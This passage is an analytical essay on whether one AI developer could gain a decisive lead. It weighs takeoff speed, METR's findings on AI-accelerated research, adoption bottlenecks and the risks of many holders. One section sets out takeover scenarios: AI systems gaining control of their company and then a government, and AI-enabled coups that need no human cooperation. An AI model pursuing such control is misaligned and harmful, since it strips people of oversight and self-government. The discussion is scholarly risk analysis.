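Christiano, whose forecast Kokotajlo had borrowed, doubted that a small project could dominate. In a guest contribution to Grace's guide, he argued that new technologies usually spread because they are most useful at a large scale. A small group does better by selling or leasing its invention than by keeping it, and larger groups overtake a small group that keeps its invention to itself. He calculated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. Its budget would then be equivalent to $10 trillion, about an eighth of world output in 2014. He thought such a jump conceivable but unlikely.

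Leading developers have since become much larger. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it takes in $68 billion a year, and would need to become only about 150 times more productive to reach $10 trillion. That is still an enormous jump, but Christiano's objection is much weaker than it was in 2014.

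The leading developers got where they are by selling their AI. Kokotajlo expected that a leading project could "go quiet" for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government, as DeepMind had run at a loss for years under Google's parent. Anthropic would find this hard, since it has committed to spend $895.4 billion on compute, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. A government could afford to keep its AI to itself for longer, because it can tax the businesses that do sell.

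Yet a developer that sells access to its model doesn't hand over the weights or the training techniques, though a rival may learn something from the model's answers by distillation. Sales can even extend a lead. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that Anthropic's revenue has been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, and points out that more revenue buys more compute. If more compute produces better models, and better models attract more customers, the company that sells the most may pull ahead of one that doesn't sell access.

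Spies and departing employees are harder to control than customers. Kokotajlo argued that they would not become 10 to 100 times more effective just because technology advanced that much faster. He concluded that a company could keep its secrets through a short takeoff, even though whole countries had failed to keep theirs during the Industrial Revolution. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. But a spy who copied a model's weights would have a working model immediately, without having to build any factories. Kokotajlo has since told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI labs think China's ruling party has "probably penetrated" the labs already. If the experts are right, the leader's models may be less secret than its knowledge of how to make the next ones.

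Rivals could also join forces. In the example with 100 discoveries a month, the leader depends on 82 public ideas for every ten of its own. If everyone else stopped publishing after the first year and shared only with one another, they would gain 90 ideas a month to the leader's ten and overtake it in about nine days. Kokotajlo replied that such a coalition would be hard to form, and that a successful one would effectively be a single project with its own decisive advantage. He is probably right that it would be hard to form, since one member could leak ideas to the leader and all of them would lose the benefits of open research. But the leader would have to worry about even a partial embargo, because so many of the ideas it uses come from outside.

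### What an AI cannot learn in a data centre

A leader that works in secret may lack ways for its AI to practise real work, as well as money. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI systems get good at what they can practise, and that they can practise very few things inside a data centre. Software is an exception, because code is itself the work and the internet is full of it. For most jobs, the available text only describes the work, so a model can read every biography of a president without learning how to win an election.

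More efficient learning would not help, Reed argues, where the relevant data don't exist. Nor would simulation, because an AI that designs its own tests can't tell whether success in them carries over to the real world. He notes that human maintainers would have rejected almost half the solutions that automatic graders accepted on one well-known programming test. In other work the right answer depends on what customers, voters or opponents will do, and nobody can record their choices before they have made them. Reed therefore expects the isolated system to get better and better at its own tests while improving much less at anything else. (His title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.)

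If Reed is right, a leading developer can't work in secret for three years and emerge able to run the world. It must deploy its models in hospitals, factories and armies, where rivals will notice them and regulators may intervene. This slows the takeoff, which makes any given lead less decisive.

A company whose models do most of the world's work would collect most of the feedback and need not share it, so several developers won't necessarily share the benefits. The argument that AI needs feedback from real work is also weakest for the abilities that matter most in a struggle for power. An AI can practise breaking into computers on copies of real software inside a data centre and check whether it succeeded, so it might be able to disable a large company even if it couldn't run one.

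### A lead over one's own government

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagreed less about whether a country could pull ahead of its rivals than about whether a company could. In his review, Kokotajlo quotes Christiano as agreeing that a major world power could pull ahead of the others technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated.

A country with no decisive advantage at the start might gain one through economic growth alone, without a war or any conquest of territory. If it started with a quarter of world output and grew at 32% a year, the rate on Cotra's measure of transformative AI, while the rest of the world grew at 2.8%, it would produce half of world output in about four and a half years and 90% in about 13. For this to happen, other countries would have to fail to buy, copy or steal the technology for more than a decade, which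 seems unlikely if their own developers are only months behind.

A company in such a country could take a shorter route. Kokotajlo imagined a corporation gaining control of the United States government, rather than fighting it, through lobbying and activism, helped by its technology and perhaps some illegality. He thought this would most likely happen after the company's own AI systems had gained control of the company. Small groups have often taken over large institutions, and they needed a lead only over the other people in the institution.

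People who seize power have always needed others to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and civil servants can refuse to process orders. If AI systems did that work, a small group that controlled them would no longer need anyone else's consent, so an AI-enabled coup is a different danger from an ordinary one. Bostrom had already distinguished the number of people who work on a project from the number who control it. Kokotajlo described to Rodriguez an extreme case in which up to five companies each run a million copies of up to three models, so that roughly ten "minds" decide almost everything.

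Such a coup would depend on whether anyone else in the country had comparable AI and could use it to expose or resist the attempt. A seven-month lead over China would be neither necessary nor sufficient. On this argument, one build could be enough to overturn a government, but a second developer might prevent that if it were willing to act and the conspirators did not control it too.

### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

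The argument above depends on whether better models help their owner build the next ones sooner. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data, interviewed about 15 employees, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

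The estimate uses Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into one score. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

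Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. The redactions are themselves a small piece of evidence for Kokotajlo's picture, since they show a leading company hoarding what it knows about its own progress. Its best models may be hidden too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace had barely changed. The acceleration becomes clear only when one includes models that the company has not released. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

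Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) why a doubling of progress implies a much larger boost to researchers. Capability grows through more training compute and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year and compute still does, methods must contribute three for the total to rise from two to four. Better methods require labour and chips for experiments. If the two are equally important and the number of chips is fixed, research output rises only with the square root of labour, so tripling it takes nine times the labour. Allowing for uncertainty and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates a boost of about tenfold. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold.

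The square root also limits how far a leader can pull away. If a rival had the same chips but its models helped its researchers only half as much, it would still improve its methods at about 71% of the leader's rate. Chips might then matter more to the race than the quality of each company's research tools.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed an early warning threshold. In early November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the acceleration threshold. Cotra concluded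 from METR's assessment and the policy's wording that Anthropic had probably already met it. The company has a commercial interest in forecasting rapid progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October version of the filing to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to rivals unless the company achieves self-improving AI.

Current models are much better at helping researchers than at replacing them. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers saw signs that this might change soon. As long as the best ideas come from people, a rival can get those ideas by hiring them.

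METR's "twice as fast" also refers to a different speed-up from the one in Kokotajlo's formula, so we can't divide 30 years by two and conclude that a 15-year lead is now decisive. Kokotajlo compared the pace of technology in general with its pace in the Industrial Revolution, whereas METR compared one company's scores on well-specified tasks with its scores a year or two earlier, when AI was already improving quickly. Test scores could improve twice as fast without shipyards and weapons factories speeding up.

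But Cotra points out that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Takeoff would then be about as short as many of the gaps in past technology races, which is when Bostrom's argument is strongest.

Whether the leader pulls away would depend on its rivals' pace as well as its own, and METR studied only Anthropic. Suppose a company starts seven months ahead and works at twice the old pace for a year. If its rival stays at the old pace, the lead grows to 19 months of the rival's work. If the rival also doubles its pace and the gap in capability stays the same, the rival can reach the leader's current level in three and a half months.

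## The view that adoption sets the pace, not the number of developers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University expect AI's transformative effects to take decades, even if the models keep improving quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but gradually. If hospitals, banks and factories need 20 years to reorganise around AI, a lead of seven months, or even 19, matters little to the economy. On this view, however many developers build transformative AI, it will not change society until people and organisations adapt how they work.

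### From a model to its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. They use "innovation" to mean turning a method into a product. Their "diffusion" includes both the spread of use and the changes in organisations, laws and norms that allow it. Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give each stage an example, a way to measure it and some limits on its speed.

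| Stage | Example | Measure | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around the same ideas |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps its users | A capable model is not yet a reliable product |
| Adoption | Individuals make simple apps with AI | Surveys | People need time to learn, and worry about safety |
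| Diffusion | Software tailored to each user | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms have to change |

Later stages build on earlier ones, but the earlier ones also need feedback from real use, as in Reed's argument about data centres. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary from the blog Second Thoughts, contrasts two AI systems. AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after playing against itself for three hours. Waymo's self-driving cars had to learn on real roads, and after 20 years of development they were still not available on freeways or in snow. A second car developer would have needed much the same road trials.

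Test results can also be a poor guide to how well a system performs at work. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

People may not use a product even if it works. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) reports that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, less than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Use rose sharply after a change to the product, when GPT-5 began switching to them automatically. A thinking model from another developer would have done little for people who were ignoring the one they already had.

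Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when a developer builds it, and that many of the limits on its power lie outside the technology. They don't predict that AI progress will stall, so a breakthrough by one developer, or by several, wouldn't count against their view. When the AI 2027 team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much like 2025. Pressed about 2035 or 2045, they declined to give a scenario because they think those futures depend on choices people have yet to make.

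### What factories had to rebuild

The main precedent cited for this view is the electric factory. Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan independently invented usable light bulbs in the late 1870s, and within a few years Edison was selling electricity from a power station in Manhattan. Electric motors were driving factory machines soon afterwards. Yet in 1900 they supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

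The economist Paul David made this delay famous in a 1990 article, *The Dynamo and the Computer* (a dynamo is an electrical generator). *The dynamo, the computer and ChatGPT* recounts that David was trying to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. He pointed out that in 1900, two decades after the light bulb, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a steel shaft that ran the length of the building, and belts carried power from the shaft to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces the move away from this system between 1880 and 1930. Many owners began with "group drive", in which one motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. They often just added motors to their existing equipment and kept the old factory layout.

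The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. David and Wright (1999) write in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that without heavy shafts overhead, a factory no longer needed reinforced walls and could occupy a single storey. Managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work, so that materials did not have to backtrack. They could also alter one section without stopping the whole plant.

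To get these benefits, an owner usually had to build a new factory, and it rarely paid to scrap an old one that still worked. Electricity also had to become cheaper. Its real price fell substantially from about 1914, and high investment in the 1920s gave firms the chance to build new factories. Electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50% in 1919 to nearly 80% in 1929. For about three decades, manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital had grown less than 1% a year. In the 1920s it grew more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

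David and Wright give electricity only part of the credit. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial workers' real hourly wage was 50% to 70% higher after 1920 than a decade earlier. Employers therefore had a strong reason to get more out of each worker just as the new factories made this possible.

Two people independently invented the light bulb almost at the beginning of electrification, but factories still took 40 years to change. By the time they were changing quickly, large central power stations, joined in regional networks, had overtaken factories' own generators. This suggests that a few large suppliers can support very wide use. It also shows that suppliers matter, because adoption sped up when they cut their prices.

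A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps its old forms, approvals and job descriptions may save some time. To gain much more, it would have to decide which approvals it still needs, who is responsible for the model's mistakes and what work its junior staff should do. It would still have to make those decisions if a second developer released a better model.

### The work that AI cannot do

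Even an organisation that rebuilds itself around AI will still have work that AI can't do. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Benjamin Jones, 2025) models how this work affects the pace of research. In the model, how much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow down the rest.

To illustrate the model, suppose a project has ten steps, each taking a month, and that doubling the money spent on a step halves its duration. If AI does five steps instantly, five months remain. The laboratory can then move the money it would have spent on those five steps to the other five, which doubles their budgets and cuts the total to two and a half months. In general, if AI does k of the ten steps, the project takes (10 − k)²/10 months.

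| Steps that AI does instantly | Months left if budgets stay the same | Months left if the money moves | Speed-up if the money moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 | 9 | 8.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 0.9 | 11 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |

AI in this example is already infinitely fast at the steps it can do, so making it better at those steps would not help. All further progress comes from extending it to more steps.

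Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress tenfold. Machines already account for about a third of research spending, and he finds that even if they became infinitely good at the tasks they now do, progress would speed up only 2.25 times. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks that people do, the limit would rise to four times, and if it took over 90% of them, to 225 times. A tenfold speed-up requires it to take over roughly half. (This is the same threshold as about seven steps in the table, which counts the third that machines already do.)

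The example and figures above depend on a number that Jones calls θ, which measures how easily strength in one task makes up for weakness in another. At θ = 1, strength makes up for weakness fully. The example and figures assume θ = −1, at which the slowest tasks weigh heavily. An earlier study by Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor covered hundreds of fields and found a typical value of about −1, though it compared teams of people, not people with machines. Jones adds that in his own field, economics, a computer can do in a minute a calculation that would take an economist a lifetime, but the field has not sped up by anything close to that factor.

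The model doesn't include the number of developers. If fifty companies all built AI that could do the same five steps, the project would still take two and a half months. A later developer would cut the time to 1.6 months if its AI could do a sixth step, perhaps by running laboratory robots. That gain would come from the new ability, which the first developer could also have added.

Jones expects the effect to vary by field. In pure mathematics or software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, a superintelligent AI might multiply progress enormously. In drug development or particle physics, which depend on experiments, the gain could be modest. The fields that advance slowly in turn hold back growth in the whole economy. But Jones treats the share of tasks that AI can do as a given, so his model can't be used to predict when that share will pass one half. Slow change can also have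 a large effect over time. He calculates that raising annual productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6% would make living standards after 150 years about 50 times higher than at the start.

### Software that needs no new factory

AI differs from electricity in ways that could shorten the wait. Power companies had to string wires to every factory, whereas AI reaches users over networks and devices they already have. Anthropic (2025) found that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and that AI reached a level of adoption in two years that took the internet about five. The company attributed this partly to existing digital infrastructure and partly to people being able to type or speak to the model without special training.

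Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". A developer can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but its effect depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was 0.125% to 0.875%, which assumes that an hour of work with AI produces about 25% more than an hour without it. They also point out that personal computers were expensive, while anyone online could try a chatbot for free.

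*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique on Substack, rejects the comparison with PCs and compares AI instead with social media, search and the smartphone, which took off within years. It also argues that surveys of adults may miss the heaviest use because they overlook the AI that companies build into their own systems.

Part of this disagreement is about when to start counting. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) count from the first usable product, which for generative AI they take to be GPT-2, released in February 2019. By the second quarter of 2026, seven years later, 45% of employed American adults used generative AI for their jobs. The internet reached 42% about six years after it opened to commerce, and the PC needed 16 years to reach 46%. By this count, AI is spreading about as fast as the internet did. But hardly anyone outside research used GPT-2,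 and counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI took only three and a half years, which would make it clearly faster.

A deeper objection is that AI might do some of the work of adoption itself. An AI agent can write the code that connects it to a company's databases, draft the new procedures and train the staff, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. *Lab vs. Life* raises the possibility that AI will adapt itself to existing jobs, whereas employers had to reshape jobs to fit earlier technologies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, traces a stronger version of the objection to the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that advanced systems would learn on the job and remove the obstacles to their own deployment. Past rates of diffusion would then be a poor basis for predicting how fast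 AI will spread.

There are already signs of this in software. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people would still have to write most of the code that turns a model into a product, which for a social media recommender can be around a million lines. *AI is Not Normal Technology* counters that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has written about 90% of its own code. If AI can write product code, the innovation stage could become much shorter.

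Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technology won't remove barriers outside the technology itself. American air traffic control still relies on equipment from the middle of the 20th century, even though the harm from the delay is obvious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI that matches human diagnosis in research settings often needs another three to five years for regulatory approval, integration into clinics and the training of doctors. By contrast, programmers adopted AI coding assistants within one to four years of their release.

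An AI agent could speed up the integration and the training and prepare the application to the regulator, but it couldn't grant the approval, accept legal liability for a missed tumour, or make patients agree to a trial. The objection therefore seems to apply to a good part of the delay in offices but much less of it in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself.

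Firms that adopt quickly might also replace those that don't. *Lab vs. Life* gives the example of Uber, which grew by disregarding taxi laws. A new company doesn't have to rebuild anything, just as the owner of a new factory in the 1920s had no old shafts to remove. But large-scale replacement has been slow. Esposito and Zhang calculate that American firms founded in 1978 or later, as computers were spreading, had only 42% of all payroll jobs in 1998. AI may speed this up. Esposito and Zhang also cite studies that find 10% to 20% more new firms in the industries where AI is most useful to founders. Those firms tend to start small, so they could take a large share of sales long before they have a large share of jobs.

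Some effects don't need many users. The adoption view still applies to a best-shot case such as a vaccine design, because regulators must approve the vaccine, factories must produce it and people must agree to take it. It applies much less to a cyberattack, whose victims don't have to adopt anything. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and want to limit the power of AI and strengthen society's defences. That may be good advice, but it implies that harm could come well before diffusion. Institutions can also react to a capability while few people have it, as they did to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

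*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026), the latest statement of their view, puts more weight on how much AI could change. They call advanced AI a transformative technology but still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit the pace more than progress in capabilities does. They are founding a research organisation to study those bottlenecks. Its subjects include the prospects of self-improving AI, which the 2025 essay barely discussed.

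### Users, firms and jobs in 2026

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, user numbers should grow much faster than firms change, and firms should change well before there is any large effect on employment. The figures for 2026 follow that order.

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September. Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (PPC Land, October 2026). Many people presumably use both. ChatGPT has grown about sixfold since it reached 200 million users, which undercuts one argument in the 2025 guide. The guide emphasized that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months but took another year to reach 200 million, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that it had already reached the people curious enough to try it early.

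Companies are further behind. Esposito and Zhang report from a Census Bureau survey that 24% of American businesses with employees used AI in any part of their work in October 2026, up from 17% in November 2025. At that pace, the share would reach 80% in early 2034. Factories took almost three decades to go from less than 5% electric power to nearly 80%, so firms are taking up AI much faster than factories took up motors. But the survey counts a business as a user even if it has changed nothing else, which makes it closer to a count of factories with at least one motor than of factories built around motors.

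AI's effects on employment are still small. American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026), or about 5,000 a month in a labour force of roughly 170 million. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, so building AI infrastructure may so far have created more jobs than companies say AI has destroyed.

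The layoff count could be too high or too low. Companies may prefer to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and the count leaves out jobs that employers never advertised. The loss of those jobs would hurt young workers most, and there is some evidence that it has. Esposito and Zhang cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other groups. But a Danish study found no effect on earnings or hours two years after adoption, and could rule out effects larger than 2%.

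Esposito and Zhang looked for a wider effect in 72 American industries. Between late 2022 and early 2026, employment at existing workplaces fell by 1.1 percentage points more in the more exposed industries than in the less exposed ones. The standard error was 1.9 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

In their economic model, if AI suddenly made computation 50% more effective and firms took time to expand their sales, paid working hours would immediately drop by 4.6%. If the same improvement spread over seven years, hours would never fall more than about 0.23% below where they would otherwise have been. Payroll data rule out the sudden drop but can't distinguish the gradual change from no effect at all. The labour figures are therefore consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but they are equally consistent with the idea that AI has not yet been capable enough to replace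 many people.

A survey of scientists provides more evidence about where the bottlenecks are. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about their use of AI. Nearly half used it every day, and on average they thought it saved them almost seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while only about 25% said it had shrunk.

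Under Jones's model, we would expect a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, because AI helps scientists think of hypotheses and write, but someone still has to run the experiments. The seven hours that scientists estimate they save is about a sixth of a 40-hour week. If AI removed a sixth of the work in the ten-step project, the project would finish between 1.2 and 1.5 times as fast, depending on whether the money was also reallocated. The true gain may be smaller, because scientists guessed their own time savings and the study was partly by companies that sell AI. A second supplier of the same kind of model would produce more hypotheses but would not run the experiments needed to test them.

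### Mathematics without laboratories

Mathematics is a better test of the adoption view than medicine or manufacturing because it has few of the usual barriers to adoption. Mathematicians don't need a regulator's approval or new buildings to use AI, and a computer can check a formal proof. If organisations are the main thing slowing AI's effects, AI should quickly change fields like mathematics that have little to rebuild.

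*I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, November 2026) describes a computer-checked AI proof that OpenAI released in October. The proof shows that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof the next month.

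The proof is an almost pure example of a best-shot effect. One developer produced it once, and every mathematician now has the result, including those who have never used AI. A second developer that proved the same theorem would have added little, except perhaps a clearer method.

Wide use has also followed. By late November 2026, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some contribution from AI, according to *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, November 2026). The effects of individual uses add up, and they soon reached the people who have to read the papers. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, had received about 800 submissions for each of its two previous editions, but the public list for 2027 showed 1,665.

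The programme committee had already changed the rules because it thought AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them (*STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*, 2026). Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), Fortnow reports a related proposal from a group of theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and test how well the candidate understands them.

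These changes took months, not decades. A conference can rewrite its rules every year because a small committee decides them, whereas a health service needs agreement from doctors, insurers, regulators and courts. Narayanan and Kapoor were right that institutions would have to change before they could make good use of AI, but "decades" seems to apply only to some institutions.

Mathematics also has a bottleneck, even though Jones describes it as nearly all thinking. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Proofs have become easy to produce, but the people who can absorb them still have limited time. In the ten-step project, AI has finished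 most of the steps, and the last is to explain the result to everyone else. AI may help with that too, but STOC's demand for videos suggests that its committee wants to see a person who has understood the work.

### A few suppliers and a billion users

More than a billion people now use AI, and most of them get it from a handful of companies. OpenAI and Google each serve a number of users that would have seemed extraordinary for the whole industry in 2023, when ChatGPT had 100 million a week. Use grew from 200 million people to 1.2 billion without each new group of users needing its own developer, so AI can spread widely without many developers building it independently.

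Most of the extra effort goes into products. OpenAI sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help adapt its models for farm work. Thousands of other firms build legal, medical or accounting tools on models they rent. These firms contribute to innovation, in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, without becoming independent developers or holders. If good products are what is missing, a country could gain more from a thousand such firms than from one more company training a frontier model.

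It is harder to say whether a single developer would have been enough. OpenAI has had serious rivals for almost all of the time ChatGPT has been available, and open-weight models have put further pressure on prices. Without that competition, a sole supplier's higher prices might have slowed adoption, unless a government had regulated them. American states regulated the prices of regional utilities, whose cheaper power helped to electrify factories in the 1920s.

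## The view that the outcome depends on how many hold the capability

A sole supplier might not remain the only one for long. The computer scientist Oliver Sourbut argues that soon after someone can build powerful AI, practically anyone might be able to. Computation keeps getting cheaper, and AI techniques tend to be simple once someone has found them. The effect on society would then depend on many different holders, including some whom nobody would have chosen.

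Sourbut thinks much of the know-how may already be widespread. Even without new insights, a developer could imitate evolution in a large simulated environment. The code would be simple, and only the huge amount of computation required makes this infeasible now. A few more decades of growth in computing might make it feasible, though almost nobody expects to wait that long, because better methods exist. Theft, distillation, published research and staff who change employers help followers catch up, but on this argument they only speed up what would happen anyway.

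Sourbut accepts that none of this is inevitable. A few buyers might hoard chips and push up prices, governments might restrict sales, or the first developer might use its system to stop everyone else. The argument also applies better to a fixed level of capability than to the frontier. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025) that the best model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching any given level falls quickly. A small firm that never reaches the frontier may therefore still gain capabilities that only the leader has today. That would be enough for some kinds of harm, since the existence of better models elsewhere does not make a pathogen less deadly.

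### When one person is enough

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovered in the 1930s that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. A government might ban physics research or confiscate glass, but the secret would leak or someone would rediscover it, and hundreds of people might each destroy a city. Real bombs are far harder to make, and only nine states have them.

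Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless society leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, states can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary widely, including a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

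How many people it would take to destroy civilisation depends on how much damage each can do. Suppose five semi-skilled people can make a weapon in a year. If it is a bulky nuclear bomb with a small yield, most cities would probably survive. If it is a germ that can kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years, because one group anywhere in the world would be enough.

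Other dangers require only two holders, which would make the second build the dangerous one. If two states each have a weapon that would let whoever strikes first win almost unharmed, fear could drive either of them to attack, even if both would prefer peace.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. In a reply also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has yet to see data showing that small groups become able to do more damage over time with guns, germs or hacking. He also worries that reasoning from unlikely, extreme cases leads to bad policy. Asking for data is fair, but in Bostrom's example the data would have looked reassuring until the day of Szilard's discovery.

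*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang, presents a more concrete version of the worry. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang fear that AI could give such a group the expertise it lacks.

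### The chance of at least one misuse

Suppose each of n holders has the same chance, p, of misusing a model in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them misuses it that year is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one misuse is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Number of holders | Risk if p = 1% | Risk if p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 63% | 39% |
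| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

Halving the chance that any one holder will misuse the capability roughly halves the total risk when there are three holders, but barely changes it when there are a thousand. Vetting holders is therefore most useful early on, when there are few of them. Bostrom makes the same point about a dangerous biological technique that at first only the staff of certain laboratories can use. He suggests that screening job applicants more closely might give society a few years to prepare.

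He estimates that once everyone has the technique, halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5% to 10%, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and the number needed is equally likely to be 1 to 10, 10 to 100, 100 to 1,000 or 1,000 to 10,000. Halving the residual then helps only if the number needed is above 5,000. The chance of that is about 7.5% if the probability within each range is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale.

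The risk also builds up over time, so even a small group of holders, though safer than a large one, doesn't stay safe indefinitely. Three holders over ten years produce the same risk, 26%, as 30 holders in one year.

### Mistakes by well-meaning holders

Holders can also do harm in good faith. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member acts only if the step seems good for the world, but judges its value with some random error. If the step is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value enough to take it. Whether the step is taken therefore depends on the most optimistic member, a problem they call the unilateralist's curse.

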